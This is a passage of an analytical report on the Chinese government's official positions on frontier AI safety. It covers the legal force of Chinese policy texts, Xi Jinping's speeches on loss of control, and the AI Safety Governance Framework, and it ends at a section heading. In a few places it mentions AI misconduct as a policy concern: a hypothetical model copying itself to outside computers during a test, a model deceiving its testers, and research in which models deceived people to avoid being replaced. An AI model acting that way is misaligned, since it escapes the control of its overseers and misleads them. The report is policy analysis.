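# The Chinese government's official positions on frontier AI safety and global AI governance

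## Who speaks for China on AI, and what would count as a binding limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. China and the United States are the two main countries developing it. Since 2023, the Chinese party and state have issued a growing number of documents on its dangers and the international rules they want. These include the Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), a short set of principles for other governments to endorse; the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 and 2025), a catalogue of risks and remedies; and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The same month, China and other states signed the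 founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The Chinese legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Some observers think the Chinese government would accept rules to stop dangerous AI work, while others think its statements mainly serve its diplomacy and industry. The evidence is easy to misread because "Beijing" in an English headline can mean Xi, a technical committee or a newspaper's editorial writers.

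### Who issues official positions

The Communist Party directs the Chinese state, including its lawmaking. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) puts legislation under party leadership. The Politburo, the party's small top leadership, with Xi as General Secretary, sets its line on AI partly in study sessions, where the leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi then gives his views. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, so Xi's public speech at the World AI Conference was unusual.

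The State Council is China's cabinet, and most ministries answer to it, including the Foreign Ministry, which presents China's position to other governments and at the United Nations. The ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, published a plan for AI cooperation with other countries around the 2026 WAIC. It also takes part in lawmaking. China still has no general AI law, and on 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

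Chinese AI companies deal mainly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI. The CAC grew out of the party's propaganda system and is one office with two names, one for party business and one for state business. Since 2018 it has formally been under the party's Central Committee rather than the State Council, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). Xi chairs the party commission it serves. A CAC document may therefore carry more political weight than a ministry's, but its exact legal status can be harder to determine.

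TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, released the AI Safety Governance Framework with the country's computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework's contributors included specialists from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

### What each kind of document can do

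The table ranks the usual kinds of text by legal force, strongest first. It follows the Legislation Law and, for standards, the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017).

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; only a law can create crimes |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Binds, but yields to laws |
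| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and other bodies with rule-making power | Binds, within the limits that higher texts set |
| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | Companies must comply |
| Recommended standard | Standards committees such as TC260 | The state encourages companies to comply |
| Opinion, notice or other normative document (规范性文件) | State Council, ministries, CAC | Generally not enforceable by itself |
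| Framework | TC260 | Guidance |
| Initiative or international action plan | Foreign Ministry, CAC, NDRC | None; a proposal to other governments |
| Speech or meeting readout | Xi, the Politburo, ministers | None |

A text's legal rank limits what it could do about frontier AI. China could imprison people for training a forbidden model only if the legislature passed a law, because Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves crimes and their punishment to laws. Under Article 91, a departmental rule may not add to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, provides grounds. The CAC therefore could not ban a class of training runs by departmental rule without such grounds.

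A document with "measures" or "provisions" in its name may be a regulation, a departmental rule or only a normative document, so researchers have to check who issued it (Library of Congress, 2014). Even then, the legal rank of CAC documents is in some doubt, because departmental rules normally come from the State Council's own agencies. But the current Legislation Law also lets "bodies prescribed by law" make rules, and that wording seems to fit the CAC.

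Standards matter more than their place in the table suggests. In the Chinese text of the Standardization Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), companies must carry out mandatory standards (必须执行), while the state only encourages (鼓励) the use of recommended ones. But a regulator can make any standard a condition of doing business. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a company must file a model with the CAC and meet the CAC's standards before it can legally launch the model in China. Nonbinding frameworks can also become binding through standards. Four months after the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which was nonbinding, TC260 circulated a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out.

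Officials study Xi's speeches more closely than most regulations, although speeches create no legal duty. One reason is the *tifa* (提法), a set phrase that expresses a political judgement. Party media repeat it word for word, and its authority comes from the leadership, as RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* explains. A new phrase from Xi can therefore be the first sign of a coming rule, though the rule may take a long time to arrive. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and in November 2026 Wang was still promising to speed one up.

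Treaties fall outside this hierarchy because they bind China to other states. The Standing Committee took a firmer step by ratifying the WAICO agreement than China has taken through any initiative or action plan, but how much the agreement commits China to do depends on its clauses.

### Experts, companies and newspapers

An episode from September 2026 illustrates how official and unofficial Chinese voices can be confused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter American controls on chip sales to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed the response to "Beijing" in its headline. But the charge of a "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s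 calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times' own news story, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed the words "hostile" and "groundless" to Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator.

Stan quoted the commerce ministry as calling the essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", and the Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Both remarks are official positions. The editorial is evidence of the political mood, since a state-backed paper is unlikely to print a line the party rejects, but no foreign government could hold China to it.

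Scientists are a harder case because some of them do represent China abroad. In February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*, found that its leaders credibly claim government support but that its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council. Foreign delegates meet these members at summits, and several of them speak with evident concern about catastrophic risk, but their views are not necessarily the government's. At the time of the study, CnAISDA neither tested models nor imposed anything on Chinese developers, and Singer and colleagues suspected that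 the party backed it mostly to gain a place in global discussions.

Scientists still influence policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, and academics often supply ideas that officials later adopt. The regulator, the CAC, published an expert's commentary on the 2025 framework on its website. The commentary mentioned threats to human survival, and its publication there gives it some weight, but the CAC did not issue it as policy.

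Scholars' draft laws can also be mistaken for government bills in translation. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) examined one such draft, which was separate from the State Council's own plan to draft a law. A group of scholars under Zhou Hui has since added whistleblower protections to its own draft, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and Zhejiang University produced another proposal in October 2026.

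In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed their own pledge on what its English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw it as a sign of "surprising consensus" with Western developers on catastrophic risk. China Media Project disagreed, noting that ten of the signatories had also helped write the CAC's standards, which put political security first.

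### Anquan and "controllable"

That dispute depends largely on how one Chinese word is translated. *Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and translators have to choose. TC260 wrote "safety and security risks" in the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, but a year later it used "safety" throughout. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in the title, although the white paper opens with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's worries about AI.

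*Anquan* also covers political security. One TC260 standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than 30 *anquan* risks, including algorithmic bias, copyright infringement and the way a chatbot answers questions about China's political system. The later CAC version lists violations of "core socialist values" first. China Media Project concluded that foreigners are wrong to read their own concerns into the word. Its evidence shows that *anquan* includes censorship, but not that it excludes catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer found both weapons misuse and loss of human control in the 2025 framework.

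"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is just as ambiguous. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. It can also mean that the people who run a machine can control it. Official texts often join the two words in the slogan "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". An invented but typical sentence would be "Companies must ensure that frontier AI is *anquan* and *kekong*."

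- If it concerns human control, companies must show that their models do no serious harm by themselves and that people can stop them.
- If it concerns cybersecurity, companies must keep hackers from stealing a model or hijacking it.
- As a demand for state control, it means that models must not produce forbidden content and that the authorities must be able to supervise them.
- If the worry is dependence on foreigners, companies must use chips and software that no foreign government can cut off.

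An official may well intend all of these at once. But a company could satisfy the last three with a model that nobody could shut down, so only the first reading is relevant to the danger that most concerns foreign AI safety researchers. "Loss of control" (失控) is more specific and usually refers to AI systems acting beyond people's ability to direct or stop them, though TC260 also used the English phrase for the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons.

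### What would count as a binding limit

A binding limit is a rule that forbids or halts AI work past a stated point, and that someone can enforce by checking compliance and penalising breaches. A hypothetical example is a rule that any developer whose model copies itself to outside computers during a test must stop training it until an inspector lets it resume, or lose its licence. The CAC's filing requirement is binding, but it governs the release of models to the public and mostly concerns content, so a company may keep training a model it has not filed. A company's voluntary promise to stop at some dangerous capability would cover development but would not be binding.

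An international halt or cap on advanced AI would fail if Chinese developers carried on while others stopped, a problem Amodei called the "toughest dilemma" of his own proposal. Anyone proposing such a plan therefore needs to know whether China has already accepted a binding limit that negotiators can build on. Otherwise, they will have to get China to agree to both a stopping point and inspectors from scratch.

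Four questions, put to each text in turn, are enough to tell.

1. Who issued it, and with what legal force? The table gives the starting point, with allowance for standards that a regulator enforces through filing and for phrases that carry Xi's authority.
2. Does it name dangers from the most capable models? Loss of control counts, and so does help with building biological weapons or mounting large cyberattacks. A general reference to "risks" does not, and neither do privacy, deepfakes or forbidden content, serious as some of these are.
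3. Does it set a point at which work must stop? That point could be an amount of computing power, a result in a test or a particular incident. TC260's 2025 framework recommends "circuit breakers" for "extreme situations", which leaves open when such a situation has arrived.
4. Can anyone outside the government or company concerned check or penalise? At home the CAC certainly can penalise companies. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi US$1.2 billion after a review of more than a year, but it withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so outsiders could not examine its reasoning. Foreign governments would need more than that before they relied on Chinese enforcement. As of September 2026 China had not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports, though Chinese standards do allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

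## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said about AI risk

Xi and the Politburo addressed AI risk on seven main occasions between 2018 and July 2026. Most of the wording repeats earlier statements, so specialists look for the few words that change. They also have to consider how each statement was published. The party publishes plenum resolutions in full, but the speech behind a study-session summary may appear months later in a party journal, or never.

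### From a formula to a promised system

The Politburo held its first study session on AI in 2018, soon after the State Council set AI targets up to 2030. In a DigiChina *Forum* on a later session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, recalled that the leaders called in 2018 for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe/secure, reliable, and controllable"). This is the main official slogan on AI, and Xi used it again in 2025 and 2026. It describes good AI without naming any risks, so its use in a new text is little evidence of how worried the leaders are.

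The next statement came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at the Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023. The leaders wanted China to attend to AGI while guarding against risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and Heide translated it as "general AI" in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. Heide thought the meeting signalled a shift, because earlier plans had rarely mentioned general systems, but the shift was towards building them. The surrounding passage, translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, is about self-reliance in technology and China's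 lead in electric vehicles. The leaders raised risk as a condition on an industrial plan and did not name any particular risk.

In July 2024 the Central Committee, the larger party body that elects the Politburo, made a firmer commitment at its Third Plenum. Its resolution, *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (CPC Central Committee, 2024), contains 300 reforms due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. One of them is a 人工智能安全监管制度, which English sources translate differently. Wagner and Zhou quoted "oversight systems to ensure AI safety", while Bloomberg (2024) listed an "AI security supervision system", which readers might take to mean protection against hackers and spies.

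China Media Project (2024) traced the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023. The initiative was a proposal to other governments. The plenum made the idea a task for Chinese officials and set a deadline, but gave no details. China Media Project looked for those details in TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared in September 2024.

### April 2025: "unprecedented" risks

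On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. No other scientific or technological subject had received two, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). CSIS, an American think tank, published an English translation of Xinhua's summary as *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025). One of the summary's eight paragraphs concerns risk, and in it Xi calls the opportunities of AI 前所未有 and its risks 前所未遇. The translation uses "unprecedented" for both, though 前所未遇 is closer to "never encountered before". Wagner and Zhou pointed out that the Chinese leadership had not described AI risks in such terms before.

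Xi also told officials to hasten (加紧) their work on laws and ethical standards and to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Scott Singer, writing in the same DigiChina forum, took this as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then and as a sign that regulation was imminent. Wagner and Zhou were more cautious, noting that China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and its revised national emergency plan of February 2025 already mentioned similar mechanisms, and that the standards bodies already had detailed workplans. They thought Xi was giving existing priorities more prominence. China still has no general AI law, which supports their caution on that point.

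The summary uses the word 可控 ("controllable") in different senses. Three paragraphs before the one on risk, Xi calls for AI hardware and software that are 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute connected that phrase with American technology controls, and in this context it clearly means that no foreign government should be able to cut off China's access to them. In the paragraph on risk, 可控 describes how AI itself should behave or how the state should supervise it.

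In the published version, Xi did not say which dangers he had in mind. Helen Toner of CSET found no mention of generative AI, language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She added that the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, older fields that were not driving the current boom. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed frontier risks. Other contributors thought the leadership was more interested in using AI than in restraining it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without a race to AGI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought policymakers would accept AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

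### January 2026: a warning missing from the summary

The Politburo held another study session on technology on 30 January 2026, when Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology lectured on "future industries", which include quantum technology, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and robots. By then about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions had dealt with technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

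Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains only a general instruction to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). Four months later the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) announced that *Qiushi*, a leading journal of the Central Committee, would publish the speech on 1 June. The published version is more specific. Xi (2026) repeats the demand for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and names three "new types of risk" that the system should anticipate: loss of control over technology (技术失控), breaches of ethics (伦理失范) and misuse of data (数据滥用).

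Anyone who relied on the summary between February and May would have concluded that Xi had said nothing about loss of control. Xinhua may have cut the phrase, or editors may have added it before *Qiushi* published the speech, since party publications can revise speeches. Either way, a topic's absence from a summary is weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it. The same caution applies to Toner's reading of the 2025 session. Her list of missing topics is good evidence of what the party wanted to publicise, but she allowed that the leaders' own thinking might be different.

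The contents of a study session summary are better evidence than its omissions, but mainly of Xi's instructions. Triolo described the sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. If Xi asks for a system to monitor AI, he may fear that AI will escape human control, want a better view of what companies are doing, or want China to look responsible abroad. The summary would read the same in each case. His private beliefs would show more clearly in decisions that required a sacrifice, such as delaying a Chinese model that was ready for release.

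The January speech is still stronger evidence of concern than most of Xi's remarks on AI, because he was speaking to the Politburo about domestic industry. Diplomacy does not easily explain a warning about loss of control in that setting. However, the warning applies to all future industries, not only AI, and the speech is mainly about growth. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) asks for "extraordinary measures" to end China's dependence on technologies that foreigners can withhold. He also tells senior officials to study more, comparing leaders who do not understand new technology to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant.

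### July 2026: the science conference

On 8 July 2026 Xi spoke in Beijing to a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two national academies and the main association for scientists. The last of his six points was about ethics and *anquan*. He said the "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) of AI and other frontier technologies is becoming more and more apparent as they develop and spread faster. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The wording supports this, since Xi was describing something already visible. But "double-edged sword" is a stock phrase that could refer to fraud or job losses as easily as to a system that people cannot stop.

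Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text beside Xinhua's Chinese summary. The summary includes the instructions on ethics, monitoring and emergency response but does not mention the sword.

The summaries also shortened a sentence about international rules. In the full speech, Xi wants China to take a deep part in the global governance of science and technology, publicise Chinese proposals, and gain more *huayuquan* (话语权), or "discourse power", in writing international rules. The Chinese summary keeps the proposals but omits the discourse power. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits the whole sentence. Most governments want influence over international rules, and wanting it is compatible with real concern about AI. Still, Xi told a domestic audience plainly that global governance is also a way to gain influence, and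 he did not repeat this to his foreign guests nine days later.

### The keynote of 17 July 2026

Xi's speech at WAIC, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is the fullest public statement on AI by a Chinese leader. Its four points concern openness and growth, risk, respect between civilisations, and global governance. In much of the speech, Xi offers help to developing countries and presents the new WAICO as a way to meet their needs.

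The point on risk begins with the familiar demands that AI be *anquan* (safe or secure) and controllable, and that countries build systems for monitoring, warning and response. Xi then uses a less familiar phrase, asking governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI, meaning dangers in the technology itself and dangers that follow from its use in society. A model that deceives the people testing it would be an inherent risk, and mass unemployment caused by AI would be a secondary one. TC260 had already made 内生 (inherent) risks one of the two main categories in its 2024 framework. Xi also repeats a demand from his 2023 initiative that AI must always be "under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). This is clearer than 可控 (controllable), which can also refer to not depending on foreign chips, but it doesn't specify whether control should belong to a model's users, its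 developer or the state.

In the same point he urges countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (泛化国家安全概念) and putting one country's security above that of others. The Associated Press report *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) highlighted this line and described it as an objection that China had raised before. Chinese officials usually direct it at American controls on chips and other technology. The objection matters for binding limits because they need a penalty for countries that break them, and withholding chips is an obvious one. China could reject such a penalty as overstretching even if it agreed that the danger was real.

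Xi mentions loss of control (失控) only at the end of the speech. In the official English, he says that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence uses the form 越是……越要 ("the more … the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more carefully people must set its direction and judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards against loss of control. This is the closest Xi has come to saying that safeguards should grow with the technology. He did not say at what level work should pause or who would check.

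The shorter official versions of the speech left out the warning about loss of control. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentions inherent and secondary risks but not loss of control. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) mentions neither, though it includes human control and the complaint about overstretching. If Xi's staff had added the warning mainly to impress foreigners, the ministry would probably have kept it in its readout. The warning was not hidden, since the full speech was available in English the same day.

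The official translation also makes Xi sound more concerned with safety than he does in Chinese. He says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), which the official English renders as China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The word "alignment" in the English text can also mislead. AI researchers use it for making a system's goals match human intentions, but here it translates 对接, the coordination of policies between countries. However, where Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, the official English uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), an unofficial translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety".

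### The list that recurs

In all four statements from 2025 and 2026, Xi calls for monitoring, warning and response in nearly the same terms, but the risks he mentions alongside them change.

| Occasion | Wording of the list | Risks mentioned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Study session, 25 April 2025 | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 (technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response), with laws and ethical standards as a separate task | "Unprecedented" risks, none of them named |
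| Study session, 30 January 2026 (full text) | The same three items, with regulation as a separate task | Loss of control over technology, breaches of ethics, misuse of data |
| Science conference, 8 July 2026 | 风险研判、监测预警和应急响应 (risk assessment, monitoring and early warning, emergency response), with laws and ethical standards as a separate task | The "double-edged sword" effect, conflicts between rules, ethical challenges |
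| WAIC keynote, 17 July 2026 | The three items of April 2025, with laws and regulations (法律法规) now at the head of the list | Inherent and secondary risks, abuse and malicious use |

The list resembles a plan for floods or epidemics, in which officials watch for trouble, warn people and respond. A government could run such a system for years without ordering a developer to stop training a model. An emergency response to AI could include such an order, and the order could become part of a binding limit, but Xi has not said that it should.

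Xi's urgency has also varied. In April 2025 he told Chinese officials to speed up their work on laws. At WAIC he addressed the list to all countries, and about China he said only that it was "continuously improving" its laws and other rules.

### How specialists read the keynote

In DigiChina's forum on the keynote, Rebecca Arcesati called the reference to 失控 (loss of control) Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She also noted the January warning, which concerned future technologies in general. She took the reference to "inherent" risks as a possible sign that Xi worries about unpredictable behaviour and flaws in model design, but she was not convinced that he shares foreign researchers' concern about alignment.

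Researchers at Tsinghua University found no established definition of 失控 ("out of control") for AI in Chinese writing, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). They distinguished between a thing no longer working according to set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that keeps insulting customers is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can immediately switch it off. The systems that alignment researchers fear most would be out of control in both senses.

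Arcesati's main evidence for a different Chinese emphasis is an essay that the party's top theory journal published the day before the keynote. She describes it as leaning towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power. People could lose control in that sense even if AI systems worked as instructed. For example, judges who came to approve every sentence that a program suggested would still have the legal power to refuse, but they would no longer be exercising judgement. This is a serious worry, and some Western critics of AI share it, but it does not imply a point at which developers should stop training a model. The remedies would lie in how courts, schools and offices use AI. The essay is also not a speech by Xi, and it may not explain what he meant.

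Alignment is a familiar idea in the official press, however. In a People's Daily interview looking back on 2025, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the core risks of superintelligence were alignment failure (对齐失败) and loss of control (失控). He also cited research in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced. This was a scientist's view and does not commit the party. But the party's main newspaper had printed the two terms together months before Xi's keynote, which uses only 失控. Perhaps his drafters thought 对齐 too technical for a speech to heads of government, or did not want to endorse the theory behind it.

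The threat to censorship does not seem to be the main reason Chinese leaders warn about AI. Foreign readers often suspect that "control" in a Chinese text means control of political speech, and the CAC's rules give them good reason to. But after the Politburo held a study session on internet governance in November 2025, CSET translated Xinhua's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025) and judged from it that Xi sees AI more as a help to the party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

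Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, attributed the new language to China's position in the industry. When Chinese models lagged, she argued, decision makers saw model safety as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, she argued, China needs to engage with shared international fears if it wants to be a credible leader and win over foreign markets. She pointed out that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI. It was in the last of five points in the January speech, and it still came at the bottom at the science conference nine days before WAIC. Xi moved risk up to second place in the keynote, before an international audience, which best fits the diplomatic half of her explanation. She left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and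 whether action will follow.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, found Xi's support for open source notable. Chinese companies have reasons to stop giving their models away, because training costs keep rising and publishing a more powerful model carries more risk. She thought Xi was not ready to abandon the policy, because popular free models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But she expected tighter regulation at home, beginning with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

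Open models are a good test of the leaders' priorities, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. Arcesati noted press reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but she could not tell whether the discussion came from worry about the models' behaviour or from fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad. A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities would also have to cover release inside China, since a model that helps people make biological weapons is as dangerous there as abroad. A rule that applied only to foreigners would suggest that the aim was to protect technology.

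## The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and 2025

When Xi spoke at WAIC of "inherent and secondary risks", he named two of the three classes of risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The technical committee TC260 first published the framework on 9 September 2024, then issued version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0, the current one, on 14 September 2026. The framework covers the dangers of AI in far more detail than any leader's speech, but it is not binding.

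### Who wrote it

The CAC guided the work on version 2.0, and CNCERT/CC, the computer emergency response centre, organised the institutes and companies that drafted it, according to the CAC's release notice (in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). The CAC's notice for version 3.0, carried by Xinhua's website (新华网) as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists other drafters, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre.

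English-language state media sometimes present the framework as government policy. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, wrote that "the Chinese government has drafted" version 2.0. But the CAC's notice calls it a "technical document" of the committee, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it with non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs suggests that the CAC likes this form because the regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and yearly updates keep it influential in the meantime.

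### How version 1.0 is built

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sets out principles, lists risks with measures to address them, and ends with guidelines for different groups of people. The four principles are an inclusive and prudent approach to innovation, quick adjustment as risks change, a mix of technical and managerial controls, and international cooperation. TC260 also says to "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and to treat preventing risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal". The Chinese text of version 3.0 keeps both aims and calls innovation the 第一要务, or "first priority".

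The list contains 26 risks, half of them inherent and half in applications. Inherent risks lie in models, data and computer systems, and include models whose reasoning nobody can explain and training data that an attacker has poisoned. They also include the risk that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures" to cut off chips and software, evidently a reference to American export controls. Such measures fall under *anquan* in its wider sense, though they are hard to see as a flaw in the technology itself.

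Application risks range from chatbot output that threatens "ideological security" to weapons, fraud and AI that escapes human control. TC260 did not rank them.

A chart at the end of the framework pairs each risk with technical measures, but the measures for the gravest dangers are weak. The chart's measure against the use of AI in cyberattacks is a mechanism to stop outsiders tampering with a model, which protects the model but not the attacker's victims. Its measure against AI becoming uncontrollable is emergency controls on systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. These controls probably do not cover a company training a model in its own data centre.

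One of the ten broader governance measures comes close to a trigger based on capability. TC260 proposed to register "AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in certain industries, but gave no figure for the threshold. Registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, but developers would not have to stop work if a system reached the threshold.

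The guidelines address four groups:

- Model developers should test regularly, write detailed reports and create "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep risks to values and ethics under control. This is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, unlike the "alignment" of policies in the English text of Xi's keynote.
- Service providers should explain what their products can and cannot do, report safety incidents to the authorities, and reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse them.
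- Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.
- General users should choose reputable products and read the terms.

### What changed in version 2.0

The drafters of version 2.0 wrote that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year, according to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article. They gave two examples, reasoning models and small, efficient open-source models that almost anyone can run. The main changes are these:

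| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | A new one on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | Proposes grading AI systems, without levels | Five levels of risk, based on three factors |
| Open-source models | Flaws in a base model can pass to products built on it | Also the training of "malicious models" by criminals |
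| Weapons | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need | Adds how models acquire weapons knowledge and how terrorists could extract it |
| Escape from human control | One entry among the ethical risks | An entry among the derivative risks, a principle and an appendix |
| Emergency measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Also circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Guidelines | Organised by type of reader | Organised by stage, from research to use |

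The derivative class (衍生, which Xi's translators render as "secondary") covers effects on society as a whole. TC260 mentioned some of these in little detail in 2024. Version 2.0 says plainly that AI reduces demand for traditional labour, and that disorderly building of data centres uses up electricity, land and water. It also covers emotional dependence on chatbots.

The most practical addition is a system for grading AI risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists three factors, which are where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A modest model that helps a few hundred pupils with homework would presumably rank low, but the same model could rank much higher if it helped to run hospitals across a province.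 Sheehan and Singer found the system rather high-level and bureaucratic. The drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it, so bank and health regulators could set the levels differently.

Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights, meaning models whose files anyone can download. The subject is sensitive because the leadership supports open source. The framework says open-source base models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but it proposes only to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer thought this unsatisfying, and it does seem to miss the problem, since criminals can train a malicious model from an open-source model that has no security flaws.

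The new principle is 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and preventing loss of control"). A matching appendix calls for human control "at critical stages of AI systems" so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". 失控 (loss of control) appeared in a heading of a TC260 document ten months before Xi used the term at WAIC.

### The passages on weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control

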